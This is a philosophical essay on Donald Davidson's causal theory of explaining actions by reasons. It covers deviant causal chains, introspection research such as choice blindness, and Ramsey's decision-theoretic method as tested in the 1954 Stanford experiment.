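# Davidson's ideal of rationality and the explanation of behaviour by reasons

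## What it means to explain behaviour by reasons

People often explain one another's behaviour by giving reasons. We say that she left early because she wanted to catch the last train, or that he kept quiet because he thought the story would hurt his brother. Philosophers of action ask what kind of explanation this is, and how it relates to the explanations that physics or physiology can offer of the same events. The most influential modern answer comes from Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher who held that we explain an action by interpreting the agent, which means fitting what she did into a pattern of beliefs, wants and other attitudes that makes it reasonable from her point of view. He also held that her reason must cause what she does, which many of his contemporaries thought was incompatible with the first claim.

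Anna works alone at home. At eleven one morning, she walks to a café in steady rain, although she has tea in the cupboard. Someone might explain why she went by saying that the muscles in her legs contracted in a certain order, that people who work alone usually go out at about eleven, or that she wanted coffee and thought the café was open.

All of these answers can be true together. The muscular answer accounts for the movement of Anna's legs, and a physiologist could extend it into the nervous system, but much the same contractions would have taken her down the same street to the dentist. A neighbour could have used the statistical answer to predict the walk without knowing anything about coffee. Neither answer explains what Anna saw in going out. Davidson (2001) argues in *Essays on Actions and Events* that a reason explains an action only when it lets us see something the agent saw,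 or thought she saw, in doing it, some feature that she wanted, prized or took to be her duty.

The coffee answer also lets us redescribe Anna's walk in the rain as a trip to get coffee, so it no longer looks odd. We also learn what she would have done had she thought otherwise. If she had believed the café was shut, she would probably have put the kettle on. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, makes the same point with the example of someone who gets on a bus because they think it goes to Westminster, and who would have got on a different bus if they had thought differently. And we can argue with Anna, as we couldn't with a muscle or a statistic, because a remark like "They close on Mondays" bears on her reason for going.

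### Attitudes, contents and two kinds of reason

Anna's belief that the café is open is a propositional attitude, a state such as believing, wanting, hoping or fearing that something is so. What she believes, that the café is open, is the attitude's content. Two people can take different attitudes to the same content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of one person who believes that snow is white and another who hopes it is. A reason explanation explains why an agent acted by giving the agent's own reason for acting. Davidson called this "rationalization", but he didn't mean a made-up excuse. He thought that every such explanation depends on a pair like Anna's, made up of a favourable attitude and a belief, and he called this pair the primary reason.

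The belief need not be true to explain the action. If the café has closed for the week and Anna finds the door locked, she still went because she thought it was open. In Davidson's example, your stepping on my toes explains my stepping on yours only if I believe you did it, and that belief explains my action even if you never touched me.

This is one reason to separate two ordinary senses of the word "reason". Philosophers call a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone has noticed it, a normative reason, and the reason for which a person acted a motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason in favour of it, and may also be the Chancellor's reason for introducing it. But a corrupt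 Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is no reason for her, as Chancellor, to do it. The reduction in obesity would justify the tax just as well in her case, but it would not explain why she introduced it.

The same is true of Anna. Suppose her doctor has told her that she needs more exercise. Then she had a reason to walk apart from the coffee, but if the doctor's advice played no part in her going, we would be wrong to give it as her reason. Some facts explain an action without being reasons of either kind. That Anna slept badly may help explain why she wanted coffee, but it was not her reason for going, and it hardly counts in favour of getting wet.

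Explaining an action by reasons always involves justifying it a little. Given what Anna wanted and believed, there was something to be said for going out. Davidson called this sense of justification "somewhat anaemic", rightly, since it applies equally to the corrupt Chancellor and to a poisoner. The action is justified in the agent's eyes, and whoever gives the explanation need not take a position on whether she ought to have done it.

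Personal-level explanations, such as the coffee answer, concern what a whole person does, thinks or feels, while subpersonal explanations concern what happens in a person's parts, such as her brain or her leg muscles. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, drew this distinction in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), where he introduced the word "sub-personal". Jennifer Hornsby, a British philosopher of mind and action, defends his original distinction. In her view, no account of what goes on inside Anna could give us the understanding we get from her reasons.

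### Laws, reasons and causes

In *Davidson*, Lepore and Ludwig trace Davidson's interest in explaining behaviour by reasons to two sources at Stanford in the 1950s. One was his work on decision theory, the formal theory of rational choice. The other was a doctoral student, Dan Bennett, who wrote a dissertation on action after spending a year in England with the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire. Reading the dissertation convinced Davidson that the prevailing view was mistaken. He argued this in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a paper he gave to the American Philosophical Association in 1963.

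The philosopher of science Carl Hempel had already attacked that orthodoxy from another side. Hempel thought that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected, given the circumstances and a general law. In his 1961 address "Rational Action" he argued that explanations by reasons have this same logical form. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out his scheme, which for Anna runs roughly like this:

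1. Anna was in a situation of kind C (she wanted coffee, thought the café was open, and so on).
2. She was a rational agent at the time.
3. Any rational agent in a situation of kind C will probably go to the café.
4. Therefore Anna went to the café.

William Dray, a philosopher of history, would have replaced the middle two lines with a single line saying that in a situation of kind C, the thing to do is go to the café. He thought we understand an action when we see that it was appropriate, without appealing to a law. Hempel replied in *Dispositional Explanation and the Covering-Law Model* that Dray's line is a norm, and that a norm cannot explain why somebody in fact did something. For that we need a descriptive statement that the person was disposed to follow the norm. This seems right as far as it goes. People often fail to do what is appropriate, and Anna might have seen every merit in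 going out and still stayed on the sofa.

The orthodoxy owed most to Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his *Blue and Brown Books*, which circulated from the mid-1930s, he argued that a claim about causes rests on a law, and that we learn laws by induction from repeated cases. But we can usually know why someone acted without any induction and without knowing any serious law, so he concluded that giving a person's reason is not giving a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* illustrates what these philosophers meant by causal explanation with a whistling kettle, which we explain by laws about gases under pressure. We don't seem to use any such laws when we explain what Anna did by saying that she wanted coffee.

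Anscombe, in *Intention*, and A. I. Melden, in *Free Action*, were among those who rejected the causal view. Melden called causal explanations "wholly irrelevant to the understanding we seek" of human action. He also argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas a reason is tied by its meaning to the action it is a reason for. And if desires caused our movements, he said, each of us would be a helpless victim of whatever happened in and to him. His positive account relied on context. When a driver approaching a turn raises his arm, we understand the movement once we have taken in the road, the turn and the rules that drivers follow, and so see it as signalling.

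Davidson conceded a good deal of this. He agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action and places it in a larger pattern. But he denied that redescription rules out a cause, since we often redescribe events by their causes. For example, saying that an injured man was burned describes the injury by what caused it. Davidson then used Melden's own example of the driver to argue against him. The driver is nearing a turn, knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raises his arm. This shows that he had *a* reason to raise his arm, but not that it was *the* reason he raised it, since he may have been waving to a friend. Davidson could find nothing except causation to distinguish acting because of a reason from merely having the reason and acting. Hampshire had called the connection between reasons and actions "altogether mysterious", and Davidson took that as a point in favour of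 any account that could explain it.

The argument from logical distinctness is weaker. As Lepore and Ludwig explain, causal relations hold between events, while logical connections hold between descriptions of events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but the fire still had a cause. The objection that we would be helpless victims if our actions were caused doesn't settle much either. Davidson answers that some of the causes of what I do are my own beliefs and wants, and that an action that comes from these in the right way is free if any action is.

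The argument about laws was the serious one, and Davidson partly agreed with Hempel about it. I can be certain that a rock broke a window, because I saw it happen, without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. On Davidson's view, if one event caused another, some law covers the two events under some description, but it need not be a law about rocks and windows. He imagines a hurricane that the *Times* reports on page 5 on Tuesday and a catastrophe that the *Tribune* reports on page 13 on Wednesday. The hurricane may well have caused the catastrophe, but nobody would look for a law connecting page-5 events with page-13 events. There may be no law connecting wants with walks either. So Anna's wanting coffee can cause her walk, and we can know that it did, while the relevant law, if anyone ever finds it, is about something else, perhaps the physics of her nervous system.

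Davidson returned to Hempel's scheme in 1976 and objected to its premise that the agent is rational. If rationality is a trait that some people have and others lack, it cannot be a premise in every reason explanation, because people without the trait also act for reasons, however bad. He thought that reason explanations do contain generalizations, but that these are about the individual. His example was President Gerald Ford, who had compromised on an energy bill to win favour with the voters. We learn a lot from that explanation about what to expect of Ford and almost nothing about people generally. One could say that Hempel's scheme makes the coffee answer too much like the statistical one. We already knew that people who want coffee tend to go and get it. When we learn that Anna wanted coffee, we learn what else she is likely to do this morning, such as try the place across the road if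 the door is locked.

The causal view quickly became dominant among philosophers of action. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning the opposing view. It reports that before 1963 many of his colleagues would have denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gives a cause of the kneeling, while today many take it to be obvious that it does. Accepting the causal view still leaves open how anyone can tell, in a particular case, that a reason explanation is correct.

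### Four questions for a reason explanation

Suppose someone tells us that Anna went out because she wanted coffee and thought the café was open. Suppose also that her landlord was due at half past eleven and she did not want to meet him. She had two reasons to be out of the house, and either would make the walk intelligible, but she may have acted on only one of them, or only because she had both. Her own word is usually the best evidence of why she went, but people sometimes get their motives wrong, especially when one motive is more flattering than another.

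The attitudes we attribute must also fit the rest of what she does. If Anna orders orange juice at the café, and it turns out that she has never liked coffee, the explanation is doubtful, even if it fitted her walk there. Davidson generalised this point. In a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that there is "no assigning beliefs to a person one by one", because we make sense of each belief only along with other beliefs, preferences, hopes and fears. Even someone who believes simply that the café is open also has beliefs about doors, mornings and what cafés sell.

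We can attribute reasons to someone who is somewhat irrational, but there are limits. Anna may have resolved last night to give up coffee, and gone out for some this morning while thinking that she was making a mistake. Most of us would readily accept that. It is harder to accept that she believed, at the same moment and with full attention, that the café was open and that it was not. The norms that guide Davidson's interpreter include that one should not believe an open contradiction, and that someone who believes two things together should believe each of them. Davidson thought that such norms partly settle what it is to have beliefs at all. If the beliefs we attribute to someone violate these norms badly enough, we should therefore doubt that we have found her beliefs, rather than conclude that she is very confused.

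We can also ask whether the thing we are explaining is an agent, or whether a mechanism would explain its behaviour better. A woman who jumps off a cliff may fall along the same path as a woman whom the wind blows off it, but only the jump is done for a reason. If Anna had been sleepwalking, the coffee answer might have fitted her route perfectly and still been false, and we would have needed a neurologist to explain her behaviour. We could even say that the kettle whistles because it wants someone to take it off the heat. That story fits every whistle, but the gas laws already explain the whistling, and it is hard to see what the kettle's wanting would add.

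## Finding the reason an agent acted on

By going to the café for coffee, Anna also missed a courier, who rang her bell with a parcel at ten past eleven. She didn't know he was coming. Her wish for coffee was her reason for going to the café, but she had no reason for missing the courier.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Davidson gives an example in which he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room, and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. His wanting to turn on the light gives his reason for flipping the switch but not a reason for alerting the prowler, even though the flipping and the alerting were the same event.

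Before we look for a reason, we have to settle which description of the action we want to explain. Davidson imagines a man who boards a plane marked "London" because he wants to fly to London, England, but the plane is going to London, Ontario. The man's reasons explain why he intentionally boarded the plane marked "London". They also help to explain how he ended up on a plane to Ontario, once we add where the plane was going. But they can't explain why he intentionally boarded a plane to Ontario, because that isn't something he did intentionally.

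It can be hard to tell whether an action is intentional under a particular description. Ferrero, in *Intention*, describes an electrician who flips a switch only to test the circuit. She knows that the room will light up but doesn't care whether it does. It isn't clear whether she lights the room intentionally. She foresees the light, whereas Davidson did not foresee alerting the prowler, but the light is no part of her reason for flipping the switch. If the switch is stuck and she never manages to flip it, Ferrero suggests that all she does intentionally is move her finger.

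### The attitude and the belief

Once we have fixed the description, we can look for the primary reason. According to Davidson, a primary reason for an action *A* under a description *d* must consist of a pro attitude towards actions with some property and a belief that *A*, under *d*, has that property. For Anna, *d* is "walking to the café" and the property is getting her some coffee.

Davidson's term "pro attitude" covers urges, tastes, moral principles, social conventions and private goals. Someone can have a pro attitude towards an action without judging it worth doing. Davidson's example is a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint and finally gives in without ever having thought it a good idea.

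We rarely need to mention both the attitude and the belief. If a sailor says she is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing, we can work out that she wants to stop it. When an explanation names an emotion, we may have to work out both. We can explain a man's leaving a party by his claustrophobia because we know that people want to get away from what they fear. We learn less if we are told that greed led a man to cheat his son, since we then know roughly what kind of primary reason he had, but not what it was. Even knowing someone's intention may not be enough to identify the reason. If James goes to church to please his mother, he may do so because he enjoys pleasing her or because he thinks it his duty.

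Philippa Foot and Thomas Nagel doubted that every action needs a pro attitude. Someone may do an unpleasant job simply because she promised to, and find nothing attractive in it. Davidson (2004) replies in *Problems of Rationality* that by a pro attitude he means a disposition to act in certain ways under certain conditions. Most of us, on noticing that we could crush a snail by putting a foot down, feel no tendency to do it. If a man does have that tendency, we need this fact about him to explain why he put his foot down. I think this meets the objection, but only because it requires so little of a pro attitude that Foot and Nagel might have agreed that every action needs one. On this reading, the woman who keeps her promise has a pro attitude towards keeping promises, whether or not she feels any desire.

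The attitude must also be general. Many different outings would have satisfied Anna, not just this particular walk, at this speed and on this side of the road. She could also have wanted coffee without going out, so her desire is distinct from her going and could have caused it.

### From "and" to "because"

So far we have shown only that Anna had a reason to go to the café. She wanted coffee and thought she could get it there. She also wanted to avoid her landlord. If she went only to avoid him, she still had the first reason, but she did not go *because* she wanted coffee. Davidson's second condition on primary reasons, that the primary reason for an action is its cause, is meant to capture the difference between having a reason and acting on it.

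Davidson's main argument is the one he used about Melden's driver, that nothing but causation has been shown to pick out the reason an agent acted on. Speaks (2004) makes this clear in his lecture notes, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. This kind of argument is only as strong as its survey of the alternatives, and Davidson's opponents have since offered several.

The causal condition does help with a different worry, that reason explanations are empty. In Molière's joke, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power. "He crushed the snail because he wanted to crush a snail" seems just as empty, and Davidson admits that it adds little beyond the fact that the man acted intentionally. But most reason explanations identify which pair of beliefs and desires led someone to act, out of the many that might have done so.

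We might find out which pair it was by seeing what Anna does when only one of her two reasons applies. If her landlord phones at half past ten to cancel and she goes to the café anyway, wanting coffee was probably enough to get her there. If she finishes her coffee at twenty past eleven and then stays until noon, with work waiting at home, we might begin to suspect that she came to meet her landlord. This is evidence about causes, but it doesn't define what it is for a reason to be the cause. Perhaps the thought of coffee made her leave home, but if it hadn't, the thought of meeting her landlord would have done so a few minutes later. Then she would have gone even if she hadn't wanted coffee, although that was in fact why she went.

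Davidson holds that wants and beliefs can cause actions even though they are states. Against the objection that only events can be causes, he points out that we often name states as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. There is usually an event as well. A driver who signals has noticed that his turn is coming up, and Anna may have glanced at the clock and remembered that the café was open. As Ferrero explains the view, the attitudes are conditions that make the action possible, and their onset is the event that causes it.

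### Can a cause be logically tied to its effect?

Melden had objected that a reason is too closely connected to its action to cause it. Davidson replies partly that the connection is looser than Melden supposed, since "I wanted to turn on the light" does not entail "I turned on the light". He also argues that a closer connection would not stop the reason from explaining the action. "It was water-soluble and was placed in water" entails that it dissolved, but we still learn something when told that a lump dissolved because it was soluble. Explaining an action by a want is more informative than this, because we don't define a want by a single test. A person's wanting coffee also shows in her feelings, and in actions that the want gives her no reason to perform.

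In *Reasons for Action* (2014), Hans-Johann Glock, a philosopher sympathetic to Wittgenstein, finds a better version of the argument in the work of Anscombe and the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. On this version, a person can want to do something and not do it. But if Anna has every opportunity to go out for coffee and doesn't even try, that counts against saying she wanted to. This is part of what we mean by "want", not something we discovered by watching people who want things.

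This seems right, but as Glock says, it doesn't show that reasons aren't causes. The reply about the cause of the fire applies here too. Anna's wanting coffee may be conceptually connected with her going to get it and still have caused her to go.

### The climber

Davidson thought that a belief and a desire can give someone a reason to do something, and cause him to do it, without his doing it for that reason. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he gave the famous example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. He never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call a case like this a deviant causal chain.

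Davidson took another example from Daniel Bennett, the student whose dissertation had drawn him to the subject. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man meant to kill his victim, and his attempt did kill him, but it seems wrong to say that he killed him intentionally. David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher, suggested that the death must come about roughly as the killer had reasoned it would, with the trigger firing the gun and the bullet hitting the victim. Davidson was not sure that this solved the case of the pigs. It certainly doesn't solve the case of the climber, because there the causal chain goes wrong between his attitudes and the movement of his hand. Adding that the climber must first come to want to loosen his hold doesn't help either, because that want might also unnerve him.

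Davidson despaired of saying what "in the right way" means. A complete answer would list conditions under which an agent always acts intentionally, and that list would amount to a law of behaviour. In simplified form, the law Paul Churchland proposed is that someone does *x* if he wants a certain result, believes that doing *x* is the best way to get it, has no overriding want, and knows how to do *x* and is able to. Davidson objected that we can hardly tell which want is overriding except by seeing which one the person acts on. He also pointed out that a person might have the want and the belief and never put them together, just as someone might believe the premises of an argument and never draw the conclusion. Nor did he think that replacing the wants and beliefs with physical conditions would produce such a law, because he had separate grounds for thinking that no strict law connects the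 mental with the physical. In 1987 he was still convinced that event, cause and intention were not enough to account for intentional action, despite what he called several clever attempts.

Later causalists have been more hopeful. Speaks describes a proposal that treats the two examples separately. A basic action is one we do without doing something else in order to do it, such as moving a finger, and the agent's attitudes must guide the movement while it happens. When we do something further by moving, the result must come about according to our plan. The climber's case fails the first condition because his fingers slip open without guidance, whereas a man who let go on purpose could do it slowly, or tighten his grip again if he saw a ledge below. The killer's case fails the second because the pigs were not part of his plan.

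This gives the right answers in both cases, but I doubt that it explains "the right way" in terms of causes alone. Anna's reflexes also guide her body, adjusting her legs all the way to the café to keep her upright, but those adjustments are not her actions. The guidance has to be *hers*, and we still need to explain what makes it hers.

A different suggestion is that the climber doesn't know what he is doing in the way that agents normally do. He finds his grip loosening, whereas Anna doesn't find herself walking to the café. Anscombe held that intentional action requires this kind of knowledge, which she called practical knowledge. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, argues that Davidson agreed with her much more than most readers have supposed. Hunter says he has no completely satisfactory explanation of why Davidson didn't then dismiss the climber on these grounds. He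 suggests that Davidson may have wanted to explain both what makes an event an action and what makes it an action done for one set of reasons rather than another, and that practical knowledge might help only with the first. This seems plausible to me, since Anna's knowledge that she is walking to the café doesn't tell us whether she is going for coffee or to avoid her landlord.

None of this refutes Davidson's 1963 claim. As Speaks points out, Davidson gave only necessary conditions for acting for a reason, and the climber example shows only that they are not sufficient. Ferrero adds that Davidson should never have expected a purely causal account of deviance, because deviance is a matter of psychology and rationality. Speaks also asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. It is partly unexplained, but a necessary condition still helps when we have several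 candidate reasons. If the landlord's visit had no influence on Anna's going out, it was not her reason, and we can rule it out without knowing exactly what the right sort of influence would be.

### Facts as reasons

If we asked Anna why she was going to that café, she might say "It's open," but probably not "I believe that it's open." Several philosophers take such answers at face value and hold that her reason is the fact that the café is open, and that her state of believing it is not a reason. Glock calls this view objectivism and contrasts it with the subjectivist view, usually credited to Davidson, that reasons are mental states.

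The difference between what someone believes and the fact that they believe it matters most when the belief is strange. Suppose Anna believes that the barista is poisoning her coffee. If the barista were doing so, that would be a reason to stay away from the café, but the fact that Anna believes it may be a reason to see a doctor. Glock finds a similar point in Friedrich Waismann's summary of Wittgenstein's views from the 1930s. I can justify a calculation by citing the laws of arithmetic, but not by saying that I paid attention to them, even though paying attention may have caused me to get it right.

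Objectivists can use this against Davidson's claim that the same thing both justifies an action and causes it. Stout (2004) observes in *Internalising Practical Reasons* that philosophers usually assume that the agent's believing something causes the action, while what she believes justifies it, and that they often conclude that there are two sorts of reason. Glock develops the objection using Davidson's own reply about states and events. If the cause of Anna's going is strictly the onset of her belief, she would never mention that cause to defend her going.

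If the café is closed, it is not a fact that it is open, yet Anna still went because she thought it was. *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality* (2018) defends "Factualism", the view that all reasons are facts. A factualist could say that Anna had no reason to go, only something she mistook for a reason. Glock allows that an agent acts in the light of the facts *as she sees them*, which makes the view more flexible but brings her beliefs back into the explanation. Davidson's account is simpler here because it explains Anna's walk in the same way whether the café is open or closed, as most of us do.

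Glock concludes that reasons are facts or supposed facts, but that we may still be giving a causal explanation when we cite them, since the explanation refers to the agent's coming to believe them. If he is right, much of Davidson's procedure still applies, though we would describe it differently. We would still look for what Anna wanted and believed, and have to ask which of her beliefs made a difference to what she did.

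An objectivist who rejects causes needs another way to determine whether Anna acted to get coffee or to avoid her landlord. The café is open and the landlord is coming, and Anna knows both facts. Glock describes two proposals that owe something to Wittgenstein. According to one, her reason is the consideration that fits the pattern of her thoughts, words and deeds. That would help if she had never avoided anyone, but she may drink coffee every day and also have a long history of avoiding her landlord. According to the other, her reason is the one she weighed in deliberation, either before she acted or afterwards. But she may have weighed both, and as Davidson observed, most of our actions do not follow any conscious deliberation. Glock leaves open whether either proposal can succeed.

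Pamela Hieronymi thinks that Davidson's account of how a reason explains an action has caused some confusion about reasons for action. In *Reasons for Action* (2011), she offers an account that she describes as minimal and formal. On this account, Anna's reasons are the considerations that she takes to bear on the question whether to go out. We explain why she went by saying that she took certain considerations to settle that question, that in settling it she came to intend to go, and that she carried out her intention. A fact about Anna therefore explains her walk, while her reasons are still things like the café's being open.

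I find Hieronymi's account an improvement on treating the agent's reasons as states inside her. It lets us describe her situation as she saw it, and it focuses on a question she had to answer. But suppose she thought about both the coffee and the landlord, and only the coffee settled the question. A causalist will ask what makes that true, and will suggest that only the thought of the coffee moved her. So although the account gives the agent's reasons a better place in the explanation, it doesn't obviously do away with Davidson's causal "because".

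### Asking the agent

The easiest way to find out why Anna went is to ask her. Davidson thought we usually know our own reasons without evidence, but he did not think we were infallible. Suppose I say, "I am poisoning Charles because I want to save him pain." I might be wrong about poisoning Charles, since I may have picked up the poisoned cup myself. I might also be wrong about my reason, since I may want both to save him pain and to have him out of the way, and not know which desire made me do it.

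Some psychologists have suspected that such mistakes are common. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware of a stimulus, of their response to it, or of the stimulus's effect on the response. They proposed that we explain our own judgements and choices by relying on general ideas about what would plausibly cause a response like ours, rather than by looking inwards and finding the cause.

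Their best-known demonstration took place in a shop, disguised as a consumer survey. PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes how researchers asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by about four to one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings.

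Critics soon complained that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly could not report. They also faulted the statistics in several of the related studies. When they reanalysed an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that people did have some access to what had influenced them. They thought it more useful to ask under what conditions people have such access than whether they have it.

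A shopper's primary reason for pointing to the right-hand pair is that she wants to pick out the best pair and thinks this is it. The position of the stockings may help explain why she thinks so, but it was not her reason, because she didn't choose the pair out of a preference for things on the right. If she says that the knit is finer, she is mistaken about the stockings, but she may still be giving the belief on which she acted. Or she may have thought of the knit only when someone asked, in which case she is inventing her reason. We can't tell which from the numbers. Nor can we tell which shoppers were influenced by position, since some would have chosen the right-hand pair anyway. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) returns to the stocking study and makes the related criticism that sceptics about introspection have misidentified what we should expect it to reveal.

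In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with colleagues, published an experiment that comes closer to detecting an invented reason. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They sometimes asked people to explain their choice, and on some of those occasions used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had not chosen. People missed most of the switches and explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Some cited features that only that face had. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. Their group later obtained similar results with the taste of jam, the smell of tea, and answers to moral and political questions.

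If someone says he chose a woman for her earrings, but the woman he chose wasn't wearing any, then the earrings were not his reason. He isn't lying, so people can sincerely and easily give false reports of their reasons. The researchers also compared these explanations with the ones people gave for choices nobody had tampered with, and found surprisingly little difference. This result is more troubling, because it suggests that we can't tell a true report from an invented one by how it sounds. But it doesn't show that the ordinary reports were invented, since a witness may describe what she saw and what she only imagined in the same tone of voice.

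The experiment also does not show that people had no reason for their original choices. Before the switch, the man preferred one face to the other, and he may well have preferred it for its smile. The switch interfered only with his later account of his choice. His story about the earrings could hardly have been wrong about what moved him to choose that face if nothing had. So when Anna says that she went out for coffee, we have some evidence that coffee was her reason, but we should also notice whether she leaves the café when her cup is empty.

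## Working out beliefs, desires and meanings from choices

Suppose Anna did go out for coffee. We still don't know how much she wanted it, or how sure she was that the café was open. She was certain of getting tea if she stayed at home, but the café might have been shut. She may have been fairly sure of getting coffee and preferred it to tea only moderately. Or she may have thought her chances were poor and gone anyway because she hardly likes tea.

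Suppose coffee is worth 1 to Anna and having nothing to drink is worth 0, ignoring the rain and the landlord. If she thinks there is a 0.75 chance that the café is open, the trip is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75 to her, so she will go if tea is worth 0.5. She will also go if she gives the café only a 0.3 chance of being open and tea is worth 0.2, because the trip is then worth 0.3. Her walk fits every pair of numbers in which the chance that the café is open is higher than the value of tea.

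If we knew what each drink was worth to her, we could use her choices to work out how likely she thought the café was to be open, and vice versa. We know neither, but decision theory is meant to derive scales for both from simple choices, as Davidson explains in *What Thought Requires*.

### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher and mathematician, saw how to do this in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He looked for one event whose probability we can discover from a person's choices before we know how much she values anything.

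Let N be an event that Anna doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. We offer her two gambles. The first gives her coffee only if N happens, and the second gives her coffee only if N doesn't happen. If she thought N more likely than not, she would choose the first, and if she thought it less likely than not, she would choose the second. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, N has a probability of 0.5 for her. To work this out, we only had to know that she prefers coffee to nothing.

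We can now use N to measure how much Anna values each drink. Suppose she is indifferent between tea and a gamble that gives her coffee if N happens and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.5 to her, so tea is worth 0.5 too. This rules out a value of 0.2 for tea, since she would then have preferred the gamble. Suppose she is also indifferent between cocoa and a gamble that gives her coffee if N happens and tea otherwise. That gamble is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so cocoa is worth 0.75.

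Finally, we use the drinks to measure her belief about the café. We offer her a choice between cocoa and a gamble that gives her coffee if the café is open and nothing if it is shut. If she is indifferent, her probability that the café is open must be 0.75. Apart from the rain, walking to the café is the same gamble. It is worth 0.75 to her and tea is worth 0.5, so the theory predicts that she will go.

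These numbers also imply predictions about choices we haven't yet offered her. Suppose hot water with lemon is worth as much to Anna as a gamble on N between tea and nothing, which makes it worth 0.25. A gamble on N between lemon water and cocoa should then be worth 0.5, so she should be indifferent between that gamble and tea. If she firmly prefers the tea, we can't remove the conflict by changing one number, because her other answers fixed them all. Her preferences don't have the structure we assumed, and we were wrong to say that tea is worth exactly half as much to her as coffee.

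Ramsey stated the structure as a set of constraints on preferences. One is that if Anna prefers coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, she must prefer coffee to tea. The constraints let her like anything, but, as Davidson puts it, they require her values to form a rational pattern with one another and with her beliefs. If she meets them, nobody can make a "Dutch book" against her, which is a set of bets she would accept but would lose money on whatever happened. Davidson counted these constraints among the norms that partly settle what it is to have beliefs and preferences.

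### The Stanford experiment

Davidson tried out Ramsey's method on real people long before he used it in a theory of meaning. He, the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel ran the experiment at Stanford in 1954. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) described it in detail, and they published the results as a book, *Decision Making*, in 1957.

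They wanted to improve on a Harvard experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had offered people gambles based on poker dice. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* explains that Mosteller and Nogee told people the true odds and assumed that people did not distort those odds, though studies of betting had already given reason to doubt this. It would be like looking up how often the café opens on time and assuming that Anna's own estimate is the same.

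The subjects were nineteen male students who had signed up for jobs such as stapling, at a dollar an hour. When each arrived, the experimenters told him he could gamble with $2.00, his pay for two hours, instead of working. If he lost it all, he would have to spend the remaining time stapling without pay. Only one person refused. The experimenters had privately promised the employment office that no student would average less than $2.00 a session, and they could keep the promise by slipping in gambles that nobody could lose.

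The experimenters could not use a coin toss as the even-odds event, because most of the students preferred to bet on one side of the coin. The students had similar preferences about odd and even numbers on a die. The experimenters therefore had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, hoping that nobody would prefer either one. All nineteen students were indifferent between betting on the two syllables, to within a cent. The experimenters also used two more dice with other syllables and changed dice after each throw, because a student who saw the same syllable three times in a row tended to think it less likely the next time.

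They then measured what small sums of money were worth to each student. They gave losing 4 cents the value −1 and winning 6 cents the value +1. Then they looked for a loss that would make the student indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and a gamble with equal chances of winning 6 cents and taking that loss. Indifference means the gamble is also worth −1, so the loss must be worth −3. For one student, this loss was between 10 and 11 cents. If he had cared only about his average winnings, it would have been 14 cents. The experimenters then found sums worth +3, −5 and +5, and checked the values with further gambles, much as we checked the value of Anna's tea.

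Fifteen of the nineteen students passed the checks. Only three of the fifteen might have been choosing simply by average winnings, so the method had revealed something about the other twelve that we could not have learned from the sums of money alone. Davidson and colleagues insisted that a failed check showed only that a student's answers did not fit together as a whole, not which answer was mistaken. Of the four who failed, two had been reluctant to gamble with their pay. The other two were very tense, asked for advice, and seemed to know that they were choosing erratically.

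Once the experimenters had measured the students' values, they could also measure the probabilities the students assigned. They gave seven of the students a die that could land on only four sides, each with a true chance of one in four. Five gave consistent answers whatever sums were at stake, and four of those five treated the chance as less than one in four. The experimenters also retested eight students after a few days or weeks, and seven gave much the same answers.

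Davidson and Suppes, in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, worked out the mathematics for a finite set of options. They too start with values and a special even-odds event, then move on to probabilities. They require neighbouring options to be equally far apart in value, so the experimenters had to search for suitable sums instead of choosing them in advance.

The experiment shows that Ramsey's method can work on people, but the experimenters did a lot to make it work. They kept the gambles simple, and they delayed most payouts until the end because winning or losing along the way changed how people chose. For a third of the students, they had to adjust the first measured loss by a cent to make it agree with later answers, and for one student they had to do so twice. They assumed that a taste for gambling had distorted this first measurement. Moscati reports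 that critics at the time doubted that the results would extend to larger sums or to life outside the laboratory.

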